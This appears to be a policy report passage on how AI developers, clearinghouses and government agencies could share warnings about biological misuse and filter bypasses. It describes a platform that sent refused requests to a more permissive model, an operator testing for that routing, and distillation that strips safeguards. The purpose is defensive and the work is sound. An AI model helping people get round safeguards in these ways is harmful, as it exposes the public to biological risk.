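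### What Anthropic shared in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a biological warning passing between companies. In May 2026 the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter how a virus spreads and evades immunity. A military institute was to do the work. Anthropic's investigators connected the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

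Anthropic's filters had protected only Anthropic's own model. The company banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and gave its findings to the affected AI developers and to government authorities. Anthropic does not name the recipients or say what they did with the findings. The operator regained access within days. Before later releases of the platform, the operator tested whether sensitive biology requests went to a more permissive model, and counted the test as failed if they reached Claude. Either a developer that received the warning did not stop the platform, or the platform used a model whose developer never received the warning or could not act on it, for example because anyone can download the model.

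Anthropic describes four other biological cases. It says it shared intelligence from its investigations where appropriate, but it mentions no specific warning to outsiders about these four. It did not publicly name the institutions or countries because the people involved are working scientists, whom it does not accuse of intending harm. A warning can therefore hurt innocent people even if it contains nothing an attacker could use. Too many warnings would also be hard to act on. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

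Some of the developers that most need warnings are the hardest to share them with. Anthropic says seven Chinese labs have covertly used Claude's answers to train their own models since February. It also found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities but does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic is unlikely to send hazardous details to companies it accuses of fraud, so a general warning from one government to another is more realistic.

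### Proposals for a central body

Each channel reaches only some of the people who need a warning, so several experts want a central body. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion center. Fusion centers combine information from several organizations, usually police and intelligence agencies. Hersman used to lead the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction for the Pentagon. She says government and industry have working channels for cyber threats but had set up none in advance for biological ones, and that much of what officials know about attackers is highly classified.

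Hersman's main example is the government's order of June 12, 2026 that made Anthropic withdraw two models over a cyber risk. Anthropic disputed the danger and restored access on June 30, after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman calls this a "pickup game" in which they made up the rules as they went. She also points to similar ideas from three think tanks, including a proposal by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for a single federal point for AI risk information.

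A center would be most useful if information flowed both ways between developers and agencies. A developer can see that a customer keeps asking about one laboratory step, and an intelligence agency may know who the customer is. But existing fusion centers are a discouraging precedent, since a 2012 Senate investigation found that their counterterrorism reports were often late and of poor quality. A new center could avoid becoming a target for thieves by keeping only a directory of who holds which finding and leaving the hazardous findings themselves with the developers.

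The federal government already has a central clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, which Executive Order 14409 called for and which opened in July 2026. It is based in the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle gathers reports of flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but mostly does not order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that at launch the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for fiscal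 year 2027.

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had oversold Gold Eagle, though it could help organizations decide which flaws to fix first. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes competing state and private initiatives that companies can also use, so one flaw could enter several systems while another enters none.

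Gold Eagle is a reasonable model for filter bypasses, because each affected company can repair its own filters. It suits dangerous capabilities less well, because a developer cannot repair a model that people have already downloaded, and the useful response may come from a hospital or a DNA company rather than a programmer. A biological clearinghouse would probably receive few reports, and its main work would be rewriting each one for very different readers.

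### The invented finding, cut to fit each reader

If the fictional developer reported the doubled success rate, the hazardous expert sessions and the working bypass to such a clearinghouse, the staff there could send five different warnings.

| Recipient | What the warning includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | The wording of the working bypass and a deadline for fixing it | The transcripts and the name of the company that reported it |
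| Health agencies | The type of attack that may have become easier, the success rates with their uncertainty, and the model's release date | The dangerous procedure and both bypasses |
| DNA synthesis companies | The type of order that deserves a closer look | The transcripts and both bypasses |
| Police and intelligence agencies | Signs that a customer is seeking the same help, and account details if there is a suspect | The transcripts and the working bypass |
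| Foreign regulators | The model version, the overall conclusion, and whether the company has fixed the flaw | The transcripts, and the bypass unless they supervise an affected developer |

None of these recipients needs the expert sessions. Other developers can try the bypass with their own test questions, and a biologist who doubts the finding can read the originals at the company.

The hardest warning to write is the one for DNA companies. A general warning such as "AI may help people misuse biology" would not change how they screen orders, but a precise description of a suspicious order could show an attacker what to avoid. A biologist needs time to find the right level of detail between the two. A reporting law could save some of that time by requiring the developer, which understands the finding best, to submit draft warnings with its report. Officials would still have to check that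 the developer had not played down the danger.

### How widely and how fast to share

Warning more organizations can speed up repairs but also makes a leak more likely. Suppose the bypass works on five rivals' models, and each month an attacker has a 3% chance of discovering it independently (all figures here are invented). If nobody warns the rivals, they take six months to find and fix the flaw, and the chance that an attacker learns of it first is about 17%. If the clearinghouse warns them, they fix it within a month, but each has a 1% chance of leaking the warning to an attacker before then. The risk falls to about 8%. If the full warning also goes to 20 organizations that cannot fix the flaw, each with the same chance of leaking it, the risk rises to about 25%, which is higher than if nobody had been warned. Officials should therefore send a working bypass only to those who can repair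 it, and send everyone else a version that would do little harm if it leaked.

Classified warnings can move quickly between officials who have clearances and secure networks. They slow down when the reader has no clearance, as is likely at a county hospital or a DNA company. Intelligence agencies can write an unclassified version for such readers, but someone has to approve it first. In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without clearances if necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. A filter bypass that nobody has yet exploited might not meet that test. An unclassified warning avoids these delays if the law clearly allows officials to send it.

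Nobody has published the response times or leak rates needed to compare confidential reporting with classification, but an exercise could measure both. Officials would give one developer a harmless bypass that also works on test models at several other companies, then time how long each company took to fix it. They would run the exercise once through a confidential channel and once through a classified one with an unclassified summary. Each recipient would get slightly different wording so that the organizers could trace any leak to its source.

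The Frontier Model Forum could provide evidence sooner by publishing how many of the bypasses its members reported also worked on other members' models. If most did, it would be hard to justify keeping such a warning within one agency. If few did, most warnings could stay with the developer and its regulator.
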